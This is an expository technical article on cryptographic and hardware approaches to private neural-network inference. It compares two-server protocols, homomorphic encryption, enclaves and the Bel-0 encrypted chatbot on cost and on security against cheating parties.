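The client splits every input into two additive shares, sends one to each server and can then go offline. For the toy neuron with weights 2 and −4 and a bias of 1, the client splits the inputs 3 and 2, modulo 35, into 10 + 28 and 4 + 33. One server computes $2\cdot 10 - 4\cdot 4 = 4$. The other computes $2\cdot 28 - 4\cdot 33 + 1 = -75$, which is 30 modulo 35. The servers exchange nothing during this step, and their results add up to 34, which represents −1. For the ReLU, they run the same kind of joint protocol that the client and server ran earlier.

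Here both servers know the weights. SecureML, an early system that *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020) describes, splits the model between the servers as well. Every product $wx$ then has two hidden factors, so the servers need prepared random numbers: shares of $u$, of $v$ and of $uv$. They reveal $x-u$ and $w-v$ to each other and use

$$wx = (w-v)(x-u) + (w-v)\,u + (x-u)\,v + uv,$$

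in which no term multiplies two hidden numbers that the servers don't already hold as a product. Catalano and Fiore's masking trick works the same way, with ciphertexts in place of shares.

Paillier encryption can also fill this role, and it suits hospitals that don't trust a cloud with their model or their scans. *Secure Multilayer Perceptron Based On Homomorphic Encryption* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2018) encrypts both. One server stores the ciphertexts, and the other holds the user's private key. To multiply two encrypted numbers, the second server decrypts masked versions of them and returns an encryption of their product, and the first removes what the masks added. The client and server in the protocol of Tillem and colleagues square a number in much the same way.

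To compute the ReLU of a sum $y$, the first server picks a large random $r$ and a much smaller $r'$ and sends the second server an encryption of $-ry - r'$. The second server decrypts it and returns an encrypted bit $i$, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 if not. One more multiplication gives $(1-i)\,y$, which is exactly the ReLU.

The second server sees the sign of every hidden sum and, as in Joye and Petitcolas's more efficient ReLU protocol, learns something about its size, although Bellafqira and colleagues argue that it learns nothing from the comparison. The first server could hide the sign by reversing the comparison at random, but hiding the size would be harder.

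The scheme also trains the network under encryption, which few others attempt, but the test was tiny. The network had to round two numbers between 0 and 1 and compute their logical AND. It got 93.1% right, compared with 98.3% for the same network trained without encryption. Bellafqira and colleagues attribute the gap to converting fractions to integers. Larger networks would be slow because each product of a weight and an input requires an exchange between the servers. A layer with 784 inputs and 300 neurons has 235,200 products, which would take over 14 minutes at the 3.7 milliseconds *GELU-Net* needed for one encryption and one decryption.

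Tillem and colleagues leave the weights unencrypted and split the private key between two servers, so that neither can decrypt alone. The servers classify two images in 9.9 seconds, about as long as the team's client-server version takes for one.

### Tables that only work once

The fastest two-server systems use no public-key encryption while they compute. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses function secret sharing, which is easiest to picture as a pair of lists. Before any input exists, a helper picks a random mask, say 20. For each of the 35 masked values the servers might see, it removes the mask, takes the ReLU, and splits the result into two random shares. Each server gets one list of shares.

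Later the servers hold shares of 34. They add their shares of the mask and reveal only the total, 54, which is 19 modulo 35. Each server looks up entry 19 in its own list, and the two entries, perhaps 8 and 27, add up to 0 modulo 35, the correct output. A real system uses much longer numbers, so the lists would have billions of entries or more. Function secret sharing compresses them into short keys when the function has a simple structure, such as a comparison. *FuseFSS* handles each activation with one batch of comparisons and one lookup, which fetches shares of the polynomial coefficients that apply to the hidden value.

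With one GPU per server and a fast link between the servers, GPT-2 processed 128 tokens in 1.07 seconds using 0.78 GB of traffic, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights processed 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds. BERT-base took 1.1 seconds, but Ma and colleagues project 9.9 seconds over a connection that carries 400 MB per second with a delay of 4 milliseconds.

By default these systems treat the weights as public, so they protect only the prompt. The keys can be used only once, and they are large, at 11.9 GB for the GPT-2 run and 160 GB for the Llama run. Ma and colleagues assume that a dealer makes the keys. The dealer knows every mask, so it could read the prompt by colluding with either server.

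### Multiplying without a conversation

All of these servers exchange messages constantly. With homomorphic secret sharing, each server instead computes alone, and the client combines two short results. *The Rise of Paillier* (Orlandi, Scholl and Yakoubov, 2021) constructs such a scheme from Paillier encryption.

They start from a version of decryption that uses a single exponent. With the toy key, this exponent is 36 (the earlier 12 times its inverse, 3), and raising a ciphertext of $m$ to the power 36 gives $1 + 35m$. The client splits the exponent into two numbers whose difference is 36, such as 2 and 38, and gives one to each server. Real shares come from such a large range that one alone reveals nothing. Both servers then work on the ciphertext 683, which encrypts 3.

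| Step | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the key | 2 | 38 |
| 683 to that power, modulo 1225 | 989 | 709 |
| Quotient and remainder on division by 35 | 28 and 9 | 20 and 9 |
| Quotient divided by remainder, modulo 35 | 7 | 10 |

The difference between 10 and 7 is 3. The servers have turned a ciphertext into shares of its message, and neither can read it.

The method works because the two powers differ only by a factor of $(1+n)^3$, which equals 1 modulo $n$. Both servers therefore get the same remainder, 9, and can use it as a common reference point without agreeing on it first. The last row gives each server's distance from that point, which is 7 for the first, since 989 is $9\cdot(1+n)^7$, and 10 for the second, since 709 is $9\cdot(1+n)^{10}$. In earlier schemes, from 2016 and 2017, the servers had to search for a reference point and sometimes settled on different ones,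 which made the answer wrong. Making such errors rarer took more computation.

Now suppose the shares of the key are 2 and 74, which differ by $2 \cdot 36$. The same steps end in 7 and 13, whose difference is 6, so the servers have multiplied the encrypted 3 by the 2 hidden in their exponents. To let them continue, the client also encrypts each input multiplied by pieces of the key. This gives the servers shares of the product times the key, which they can use as the next exponents. As with bootstrapping, the client has to assume that encrypting a key under itself is safe.

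The servers can multiply an intermediate result by encrypted inputs as often as they like, but they cannot multiply two intermediate results together. These operations are enough to evaluate the branching programs that Ishai and Paskin handled with nested ciphertexts. The client gets the result with one subtraction instead of many decryptions.

It is not enough for a deep network. The servers can compute the weighted sums by treating the weights as inputs, but even the square activation multiplies a hidden sum by itself. They can rebuild the second factor from the inputs, but with 300 neurons per layer, each extra layer then multiplies the work by about 600. A ReLU would need the individual bits of the hidden sum, which the servers don't have.

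Homomorphic secret sharing may be more useful for preparation. Orlandi and colleagues use the same kind of conversion to let two parties, after publishing one key each, generate any number of the random oblivious transfers that many ReLU protocols rely on. Each transfer takes about 128 exponentiations, so the method saves traffic but not computing time.

### If the servers collude

Two servers that pool their shares can read everything, and the client would not notice, since the messages it receives would be the same. Even if the servers don't conspire, a court could order both to hand over their records, or one intruder could break into both. In *SECO*, Chen and Khisti (2024) call non-collusion a strong assumption that may not fit practical settings. Their design protects the input even if most of the servers collude, as long as they follow the protocol, but the user has to help compute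 the first layers.

The argument for the assumption is that it allows tools that need less computation, such as additive encryption instead of the fully homomorphic encryption a single server would need. Bellafqira and colleagues assign the two roles to separate cloud companies, which could satisfy a hospital if the companies are competitors in different jurisdictions. For a commercial language model, it is less clear who would run the second server, since the provider would have to find an independent company to do half of every computation.

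### A processor that shuts out its operator

With confidential computing, the client needs only one server, which runs the network unchanged, including its softmax, on ordinary numbers inside protected hardware. *Confidential Computing Primer*, from the language-model company Cohere, describes this hardware. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that never leave the chip. Administrators, the operating system outside and the software that manages the virtual machines can read only ciphertext. The protection also covers recent NVIDIA GPUs, which do most of the computation and connect over an encrypted link.

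The client still has to know that it is talking to such an enclave and not to an ordinary computer that pretends to be one. Remote attestation provides the proof. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* sets out the procedure, which on AMD processors goes as follows:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the firmware, the operating system and the inference software.
2. The enclave generates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays inside.
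3. The client's software sends a fresh random number. The hardware answers with signed evidence that covers the fingerprints, the random number and the enclave's public key. The signing key traces back to secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The client's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a published list of approved ones. NVIDIA checks the GPU's part.
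5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its request to the enclave's public key. If not, it sends nothing.

The random number stops a server from replaying old evidence. Signing the public key matters even more. Without that signature, a dishonest host could forward evidence from a real enclave but give the client the host's own key, and then read the request.

Attestation proves which program is running, but that program could still save a copy of every prompt. Cohere acknowledges this and responds that its code is open source, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the fingerprints. It also signs each approved version and records the signature in a public log. A harmful version could still pass the check, but there would be a public record of it.

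Attestation can protect the weights too. In an arrangement NVIDIA describes, the model runs on the customer's premises, and a key service releases the key to the encrypted weights only after checking the attestation evidence. A hospital could then run a provider's network on site without being able to copy it.

### Who uses it

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, on its own chips and in its own data centers. Apple requires that nobody but the user can see the data, not even Apple's staff during processing, and that the system keeps nothing after it has answered. In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google Cloud, its first use outside Apple's own infrastructure (Help Net Security, *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*). According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, that version combines NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security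 chip, under the same requirements. Outside checks include an examination by the auditor Ernst & Young of the controls over the system that provisions the servers (Apple, 2026). Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp are built on the same principle.

Cohere added an encrypted version to Model Vault, its service for dedicated deployments, on 16 September 2026. Cohere said the encrypted version would cost no more than the ordinary one and that it planned to publish the full serving software, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes the product as a beta with separate pricing. It also says that if a court ordered Cohere to hand over prompts, the company would have no readable text to produce.

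Cohere describes the slowdown as modest, without giving a figure. Computation inside the GPU runs at its usual speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU. A modest slowdown is plausible for a chat model, because its prompts are small and its weights stay on the GPU between requests.

### What the hardware doesn't stop

Cohere's *Security Model* lists the risks that remain. Someone who shares the machine may infer secrets from timing or processor cache use. Someone with deep physical access may probe the chips. Outsiders can still see when a request arrives, how large it is and which model it uses, and the operator can switch the machine off. Some of the firmware is closed source, so customers have to trust the manufacturers.

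In October 2025, university researchers published several physical attacks on sealed hardware, using inexpensive equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestation evidence, which would let an attacker produce valid evidence for a machine that offers no protection. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks.

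The client wants protection from the operator, who owns the building and can open the server, so keeping outsiders away from the hardware isn't enough. Attestation measures software, so it can't reveal a probe on the memory. Operators can fairly answer that an enclave still protects against likelier dangers, such as a curious administrator, a remote intruder or a log that someone forgot to delete. Apple also requires non-targetability, meaning that an attacker can't target a particular user without trying to compromise the whole system. An insider who had opened one server should then be unable to direct a chosen person's requests to it.

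## Where the answers part on cost: traffic, computing time and scale

Sealed hardware slows a model down only a little, and two servers that split the input between them can answer within seconds over a fast link. A client that trusts neither a chip maker nor a second company has to wait longer, because joint protocols need traffic and round trips that grow with the neural network's depth, while fully homomorphic encryption needs far more computing time on the server.

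Researchers disagree about whether heavy traffic or heavy computation is easier to accept. Jeong and colleagues call joint computation "the practical design point" for inference with exact activations. Lim and colleagues, in their 2026 tutorial on encrypted language models, consider the traffic of joint computation an obstacle to scaling. They concentrate on fully homomorphic encryption, although they name the amount of computation it requires as its main drawback.

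### How long the client waits

A simple formula covers both cases:

$$T = R\cdot d + \frac{B}{b} + C.$$

Here $R$ is the number of round trips, $d$ the delay of each one, $B$ the traffic in bytes, $b$ the bandwidth in bytes per second, and $C$ the computing time of both parties. Real programs can compute while they send, so the formula gives a slight overestimate. A provider can shorten $C$ by buying faster machines, but it can't change the client's internet connection or the distance between them.

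Suppose a joint protocol sends 1 GB in 300 round trips and needs 30 seconds of computing, while a fully homomorphic server computes for 100 seconds and exchanges 1 MB with the client. In the table, the data-centre link has the speed that Jeong and colleagues used for their fast network, and the home connection has a modest 20 megabits per second.

| | Data-centre link: 384 MB/s, 0.3 ms | Home connection: 2.5 MB/s, 30 ms |
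|---|---|---|
| Joint protocol | 0.1 + 2.6 + 30 = 33 s | 9 + 400 + 30 = 439 s |
| Fully homomorphic | 0 + 0 + 100 = 100 s | 0 + 0.4 + 100 = 100 s |

With the same cryptography and computers, the joint protocol takes a third as long as the alternative in the data centre but four times as long at home.

Paillier encryption does well by this formula when the client needs only a weighted sum, and it is hard to beat for a single query to a small linear model. For a linear model with 784 inputs, the client uploads 0.4 MB and gets one ciphertext back, which takes about 0.2 seconds on a home connection. Encrypting the inputs would take up to 2.9 seconds at the speed measured for *GELU-Net*, so the whole query would take up to about three seconds. The server needs only the number $n$ and no evaluation keys.

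### One small network, computed both ways

Most published timings come from different machines and different networks. But in *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques*, presented in October 2025, Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov ran the same network, with three inputs and two layers, under CKKS and under garbled circuits on the same virtual machine with eight processor cores.

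| | No encryption | Garbled circuits | CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.24 ms | 39 ms | about 4.8 s |
| Slowdown | – | 161 times | over 20,000 times |
| Traffic | – | 3.9 MB | 159 MB |
| Round trips | – | 7 | 1 |
| Server memory | – | 11 MB | 1,054 MB |

CKKS does worse on every measure except round trips, but most of its time goes to the initial setup. In Cheerla and colleagues' breakdown, setup takes about 4.8 seconds and each layer only about 0.02 seconds. Setup also produces nearly all the traffic, because it includes sending the evaluation keys. Later CKKS queries need about 1 MB each, whereas with garbled circuits the server has to send a new circuit for every query.

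With these numbers, the formula gives a different picture for a client that comes back. (The later CKKS queries leave out the client's encryption and decryption, which take a few milliseconds.)

| | Data-centre link | Home connection |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits, every query | 0.05 s | 1.8 s |
| CKKS, first query | 5.2 s | 68 s |
| CKKS, later queries | 0.04 s | 0.5 s |

In a data centre, the two methods take about the same time from the second query on. On a home connection, CKKS makes up for its slow start after about 50 queries. The real number is probably higher, because home connections usually download faster than they upload and most of a garbled circuit's traffic goes from server to client. A hospital with a steady stream of scans would still reach that number within days.

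The comparison is fair on hardware, security model and network size, but less fair on what the two programs compute. Under CKKS, Cheerla and colleagues replaced ReLU with the square function without retraining, and the outputs differed from the unencrypted network's by up to 122%. The garbled-circuit version kept the exact ReLU, and its outputs differed by at most 23%, mostly because both versions approximated the final sigmoid with a rough polynomial. A network trained with the square function would avoid the error caused by this replacement.

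The test also used almost none of CKKS's capacity, since each ciphertext had room for 8,192 numbers and held only three. With a thousand inputs, CKKS's time per layer would hardly have changed, while the garbled circuit would have grown with each added input.

For the same reason, the forecast by Cheerla and colleagues holds only for layers as small as theirs. They measured about 1.8 MB of extra traffic for the second layer and conclude that a network of five to ten layers would need 9 to 18 MB in one direction. The 188,000 ReLUs of ResNet-20 alone would take about 1.5 GB as garbled circuits.

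### Networks for full-size photographs

For larger image networks, the best recent times come from joint protocols. Jeong and colleagues ran ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, with their own system Jaguar, with *Cheetah* from 2022, and with Rhombus, which changes some of *Cheetah*'s layers to make the server's replies more compact. All three ran on four threads of the same server processors. The table gives the measured times on two links and the formula's prediction for the home connection.

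| System | Traffic | 384 MB/s, 0.3 ms | 62.5 MB/s, 20 ms | Home (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheetah* | 1.40 GB | 121 s | 143 s | 680 s |
| Rhombus | 0.79 GB | 97 s | 111 s | 415 s |
| Jaguar | 1.01 GB | 32 s | 52 s | 440 s |

The last column assumes the same computing time and 150 to 300 round trips, a rough count based on the difference between the two measured columns. Jaguar is three times as fast as Rhombus in a data centre but slightly slower at home, because it sends more data. The two are equally fast at about 3.5 MB per second. A home user's laptop would also be slower than the server processor used as the client in these tests.

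Round trips can slow a step even when it sends little data. *Cheetah*'s protocol for truncating numbers after each ReLU produces less than 2% of its traffic, yet it took 1.1 seconds on the fast link and 3.2 seconds on the slower one. Bandwidth explains only about 0.3 seconds of the increase. The rest corresponds to about 90 round trips, or roughly two for each of the network's 49 ReLU layers. Jaguar's server truncates the ciphertexts itself, which removes this delay.

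For their main comparison, Jeong and colleagues turned off the processors' vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. Turning them on cut Jaguar's time on the fast link from 32 to 26 seconds. *Cheetah* relies on polynomial transforms that should also run faster with these instructions, so Jaguar's 3.7-fold lead may not hold on a server with ordinary settings.

Traffic figures can differ considerably even for the same system on the same network. Huang and colleagues, who built *Cheetah*, reported 2.3 GB for ResNet-50, whereas Jeong and colleagues measured 1.4 GB, most likely because they used shorter fixed-point numbers. Anyone who compared Jaguar's 1.0 GB with the original 2.3 GB would credit Jaguar with savings that probably come from lower precision.

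*OptiPrime* reports shorter times, 2.9 seconds for ResNet-18 and 14.6 seconds for ResNet-50. These don't show that its protocol is better than Jaguar's, because its server used 16 threads and an FPGA, a chip that can be configured for one task, here homomorphic encryption. Adding only the chip to *Cheetah* made whole predictions 1.7 to 2.4 times faster on a fast link and 1.2 to 1.7 times faster on a slow one. OptiPrime's more compact replies then made predictions up to a further 3.3 times faster on the slow link, but at most 1.6 times faster on the fast one. The chip shortens $C$ and the new protocol reduces $B$, so each helps most where the other term is small.

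*OptiPrime*'s gain over *Cheetah* depends on polynomial length. All systems in the main tests used polynomials with 8,192 coefficients, although *Cheetah* was built around 4,096. Longer polynomials make *Cheetah* send more useless coefficients, while *OptiPrime*'s traffic stays the same. On the slow link, *OptiPrime* was 4.2 times as fast as *Cheetah* for ResNet-50 at 8,192 coefficients and 2.7 times as fast at 4,096. The smaller factor is fairer and still a large improvement. *OptiPrime* kept its advantage at every bandwidth tested, from 10 MB to 1 GB per second.

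Neither Jaguar nor *OptiPrime* competes directly with a server that works alone. The nearest counterpart is Orion, which took 10,820 seconds to run ResNet-34, a somewhat smaller network, on one processor thread in tests by Biswas and colleagues. Even if four threads made Orion four times as fast, it would take 45 minutes, and by the formula Jaguar would be faster on any connection above about 0.4 MB per second.

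Fully homomorphic encryption has more to gain from faster hardware, however, because nearly all of its time is computing time. If an accelerator made Orion's server a hundred times as fast as that single thread, a prediction would take 108 seconds. Jaguar would then be faster only on connections above about 14 MB per second, and a home user would be better off with Orion, whose server works alone once it has the evaluation keys. The comparison is loose, since the networks and machines differ and Orion replaces ReLU with polynomials. But it shows how the two camps can draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers when they make different assumptions about the provider's hardware.

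Differences in security level don't distort these recent comparisons much, because Jeong and colleagues, *OptiPrime*, and Cheerla and colleagues all chose parameters for 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attacks need about $2^{128}$ steps. The Paillier system that Piva and colleagues timed in 2008 used a 1,024-bit key, for which the usual estimate is about $2^{80}$ steps. Its times would be considerably longer with a key of modern size.

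### Text from a joint protocol

Joint protocols can also generate text, but far more slowly than they classify images. *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoGen, a joint protocol that reuses the encrypted keys and values of earlier tokens. The client occasionally helps refresh these ciphertexts, which takes less than 1% of the total time.

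They tested it with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 transformer blocks, on a workstation with a 16-core processor. They compared it with BOLT, an earlier protocol for transformers that classify text. The table gives how many seconds one block takes for one new token.

| Length of text | BOLT | CryptoGen | CryptoGen's attention products alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
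| 128 tokens | 28.4 | 16.5 | 7.3 |
| 256 tokens | 81.1 | 33.8 | 24.6 |
| 512 tokens | 225.7 | 65.6 | 56.7 |

With stored ciphertexts, the products with known weights take about 7 seconds at any text length, while BOLT's take from 5 to 45 seconds as the text gets longer. The time for the attention products still grows with the length of the text, and at 512 tokens they account for 86% of the time. For all 12 blocks, the table implies about 13 minutes for a single token, compared with 45 minutes for BOLT.

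BOLT is a weak baseline here because its designers did not intend it to generate text. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by filling the space for the answer with placeholder tokens and rerunning the model on the whole text for each new token. Any system with a cache would be faster. They report that CryptoGen has 4.4 to 7.6 times lower latency per token for texts of 128 to 512 tokens, but their times per block show only a 1.7 to 3.4 times reduction. The lower figures are safer to rely on because they break them down by operation.

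A real network connection would add to these times. Softmax, GELU and normalisation, the steps in which client and server exchange messages, took only about 2.3 seconds per block at 512 tokens, but Zhang and colleagues describe a set-up with a single workstation and no network link. If these steps needed 50 round trips per block, a delay of 30 milliseconds would add 18 seconds to every token. A chatbot would incur the network delays again for each token it generates, whereas an image network incurs them only once per image.

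### Bel-0

Lim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing systems for fully encrypted language models "remain far from practical deployment". On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company that grew out of KU Leuven's cryptography group, opened Bel-0, a public chatbot that runs on such a system. De Poorter, who heads the company, reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026) that it runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. It begins its answer within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. He puts this at more than 20 times the speed of the best academic prototypes, but he doesn't identify them or their hardware.

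Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that the server computes all 32 transformer blocks under CKKS with the model's original weights, at a stated security level of 128 bits. The server also chooses each next token under encryption, so the client has nothing to do until it decrypts the answer.

The progress over earlier encrypted transformers looks large. *Tricycle* needed 100.5 seconds on one GPU to run a text of 128 tokens through BERT-base, a model with about 110 million weights. Bel-0 accepts prompts of the same length and produces its first token within five seconds, or 40 seconds of GPU time, from a model with some 70 times as many weights. The B200 is a powerful recent chip, which explains part of the improvement but is unlikely to explain most of it.

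Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than a conventional chatbot and costs more than 600 times as much to run. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), a French summary of a WIRED report, which gives speeds of two words per second for Bel-0 and about 140 for a conventional model. Eight GPUs working 70 times as long use 560 times as much GPU time, which is roughly consistent with the cost figure if the conventional model has a GPU to itself. In practice a provider serves many users on one GPU at once, which makes the conventional model cheaper still.

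The journalist who tried Bel-0 got some answers that were partly or completely wrong. Small models make such mistakes without encryption too, so the errors are weak evidence about the cryptography. A fair test would be to ask the unencrypted Llama the same questions and compare the answers. Le Fil IA reports that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called Bel-0 a real advance, though mainly for its promise.

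#### What the company concedes

In Belfort's *Current limitations*, the company gives the speed more exactly, as 1.7 tokens per second, and sets out what the preview can't do:

- A prompt may have at most 128 tokens, and prompt and answer together at most 513. The encrypted cache has to stay in GPU memory and grows with every token.
- Each conversation consists of one question and one answer, because a follow-up would have to carry the encrypted history with it.
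- The system serves one user at a time.
- The client gets no proof that the server ran the model it promised.

Belfort recommends Bel-0 for work that can wait, such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight. At these speeds a 100-token answer takes about a minute, so eight GPUs could produce about 450 in an eight-hour night. The length limit is a bigger problem than the speed. A 128-token prompt holds about a hundred words, including the instructions, and few patient records are that short. Belfort describes handling longer texts as an engineering task that involves spreading the prompt and the cache over several ciphertexts and retuning the precision of the approximations. Longer texts may also be much slower to process. CryptoGen's attention products took eight times as long at 512 tokens as at 128, although it uses a different scheme on much weaker hardware.

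Bel-0 does best on traffic. A request adds about 0.5 MB, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt, and streaming a 100-token answer brings the total to about 1.4 MB. Even on the slow home connection, this transfer takes about half a second out of a minute, so the user would notice faster GPUs but not a faster connection.

#### Who holds the key

De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key that decrypts the answer, which describes the system's design. In the public preview, however, all users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can read it. According to Le Fil IA, the key is also on the company's server, so Belfort could decrypt the conversations. Belfort tells visitors on the chat page not to "submit real sensitive data". The preview proves that the computation works at this speed, but it gives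 users no privacy.

The system uses one shared key because the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for every secret key, and with a shared key it stores only one set. Belfort reports that testers have already run the system with their own keys, and it plans to give each user or organisation a separate key in future releases. The client will then have to upload the 45 GB once, which takes two minutes over the data-centre link and five hours from home. The upload is still smaller than the 160 GB of keys that the two-server system of Ma and colleagues used up in a single run of a Llama model of the same size.

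#### What an answer costs

Serving one user at a time wastes most of the GPUs' capacity. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, and it plans to offer this in 2027. At that rate, a 100-token answer would cost about 3.6 cents and a million tokens about $360. Providers have sold unencrypted access to models of this size for well under a dollar per million tokens, so encrypted inference would still cost several hundred times as much.

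A client could also avoid the gap by running the model itself. Llama 3.1 8B is public, so a hospital can download it and run it on one GPU of its own, with no cryptography and no loss of privacy. Lim and colleagues list this as one of the four main routes to private use of a language model, but the client needs the weights and a strong enough machine. The case for encrypted inference therefore depends on models that clients can't get or can't run. Belfort aims to run models with 27 billion and then 70 billion weights in its next two generations, and the first of these models is designed for encrypted computing from the start. De Poorter expects special-purpose chips to make encrypted AI cheaper by 2029 than running a model in-house. That is an easier target than matching the price of ordinary cloud services, because a company that buys its own GPUs pays for them even when they are idle.

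## Where the answers part on security: cheating parties and mathematical assumptions

The fast joint protocols, from *Cheetah* to Jaguar, get their speed partly by assuming that both parties follow the rules. All the answers also depend on some mathematical problem being hard or some hardware or company being trustworthy. Two announcements, on 30 November and 5 December 2026, have raised doubts about the mathematical assumptions.

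### A client that changes its share

In a joint protocol the client sees only masked sums, so the 785-query calculation doesn't work. But the client enters its own share into the ReLU step, and a semi-honest protocol doesn't check that the share is correct.

In the toy neuron, the client holds 19 and the server 15, which sum to −1 modulo 35. If the client enters 24 instead of 19, the parties compute the ReLU of 4 and end up with shares of 4. The client then subtracts 5 from its new share, and the hidden value is −1 again, as if the layer had no activation. If the client enters 14, the sum becomes −6 and the ReLU returns 0. The client can then add 1 to its new share, which makes the next layer's input 1 regardless of what the scan contained.

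A client that controls a layer's inputs can recover the last layer's weights and biases as if it were a linear model. This takes 513 queries if the layer has 512 inputs and ten outputs. To recover the layer before it, the client bypasses the ReLUs in between, so that the ten scores become known linear combinations of that layer's sums. Each query then gives only ten equations. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons has 262,656 weights and biases, so recovering it takes about 26,000 queries, compared with 513 if the client saw the sums unmasked.

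*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of this kind on many of the leading protocols of the time. The attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only predictions, and it works on much deeper networks.

The repair attaches a tag to every shared value. The server picks a secret number, say 9, and the parties hold shares of both the value and 9 times the value, modulo a prime such as 37. A client that adds 5 to its share of the value must also add 45, which is 8 modulo 37, to its share of the tag. It doesn't know the 9, so it has to guess, and its chance of guessing right is one in 37. With a 40-bit prime, the chance is about one in a trillion. The client gets the random strings for its share in the garbled circuit only if the tag matches the value.

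Compared with the same protocol without checks, Muse's online phase took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long and needed 1.4 times the traffic. Most of the extra work is in the offline phase. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) needs 23 to 29 times less traffic than Muse and runs up to 11.4 times faster, mainly because of a new ReLU step. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) reported in *SIMC 2.0* that whole predictions ran another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster. The 2025 work on private image networks that penalises out-of-range activations also defends against cheating, with the help of a third party.

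On these figures, protection against a cheating client is practical, but Jaguar and *OptiPrime*, both from 2026, leave it out. Their arithmetic may be part of the reason. Tags work well modulo a prime, but the fastest comparisons work modulo a power of two, where simple tags are weak. Modulo 32, for instance, a client can add 16 to its share. The tag must then change by 16 times the secret number, which is either 0 or 16, so the client can guess the change correctly half the time.

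A fully homomorphic system gives the client no shares to alter, but the client can still send extreme inputs, such as a pixel value of 1,000. If the server has replaced ReLU with polynomials, that input pushes them far outside the range where they approximate ReLU, and the answer may reveal more about the weights than any prediction on a valid input would. The server can't check the size of an encrypted number without a slow encrypted comparison.

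### A server that cheats

A dishonest server's simplest attack is to return a wrong answer. It might run a cheaper model than it advertises, or add a constant to the encrypted result, as in the Paillier example where 14 became 15. Encryption still hides the scan, but the hospital acts on a false result.

In a joint protocol, a cheating server can also learn about the input. The client collects the random strings for the bits of its share by oblivious transfer. Suppose the server offers the correct string for 0 and an invalid string for 1. The client's circuit then fails only if that bit is 1, so if the client complains or retries, the server learns one bit of the client's share. Because the server knows its own share, it also learns something about the hidden value.

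A client can test the server by mixing its scan with images whose correct answers it knows. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) builds on this. Suppose the client sends five copies of the scan and 20 test images in random order, and accepts the answer only if the five copies agree and every test comes out right. To get a wrong answer accepted, the server would have to falsify exactly the five copies. It can't see which images are which, so its chance of picking them is one in 53,130. This takes 25 predictions for one answer, although the same tests can check many scans at once. With *Fusion*, ResNet-50 took 8.7 minutes and about 11 GB over a long-distance connection. In a separate comparison, *Fusion* was 48 times faster than an existing protocol that forces correct behaviour cryptographically.

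With fully homomorphic encryption, the server can attach a proof that it did the computation correctly. The client can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. Thibault and Walter (2024), in *Towards Verifiable FHE in Practice*, proved a single TFHE bootstrapping in just under 20 minutes on a large server. The proof was about 200 KB, and checking it took less than 10 milliseconds. At one bootstrapping for each of ResNet-20's 188,000 ReLUs, the proofs would take about seven years. Better proof systems should shorten this, but in 2024 the approach was still very far from usable, and Bel-0 offers no proof either. Attestation can show that the server ran the right computation with almost no extra work, provided that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

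### Sharing a CKKS result can give away the key

Even a server that follows the protocol can recover the client's secret key if the client shares a decrypted CKKS result with it. Li and Micciancio discovered this attack (*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, 2021).

Decryption under CKKS leaves the noise in the last digits. In the earlier toy example, the ciphertext (61, 120) decrypts to 301 under the key $s = 2$, which the client reads as 3.01. The server already has the ciphertext. If the client reports "3.01" back to it, the server can write

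$$61 + 120\,s = 301$$

and solve for $s = 2$. In a real ciphertext, 120 is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients and so is $s$, but the equation supplies as many linear equations as there are unknowns. The hard part of a lattice problem is the unknown noise, and here the client has handed it over. Li and Micciancio recovered keys from the major open-source CKKS libraries in modest running times. With the key, a server can read everything the client ever sent under it.

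A client that keeps its results to itself is safe from this. But a hospital might send a score back to the provider in a bug report, or publish exact scores in a study that the provider can read.

The fix is to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, proved how much noise is enough and that much less would not be. The noise makes the shared answer lose digits, so the client must start with a larger scale. The noise must also match the worst error the computation could have produced. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) recovered keys in the OpenFHE library when its added noise was based on the typical error.

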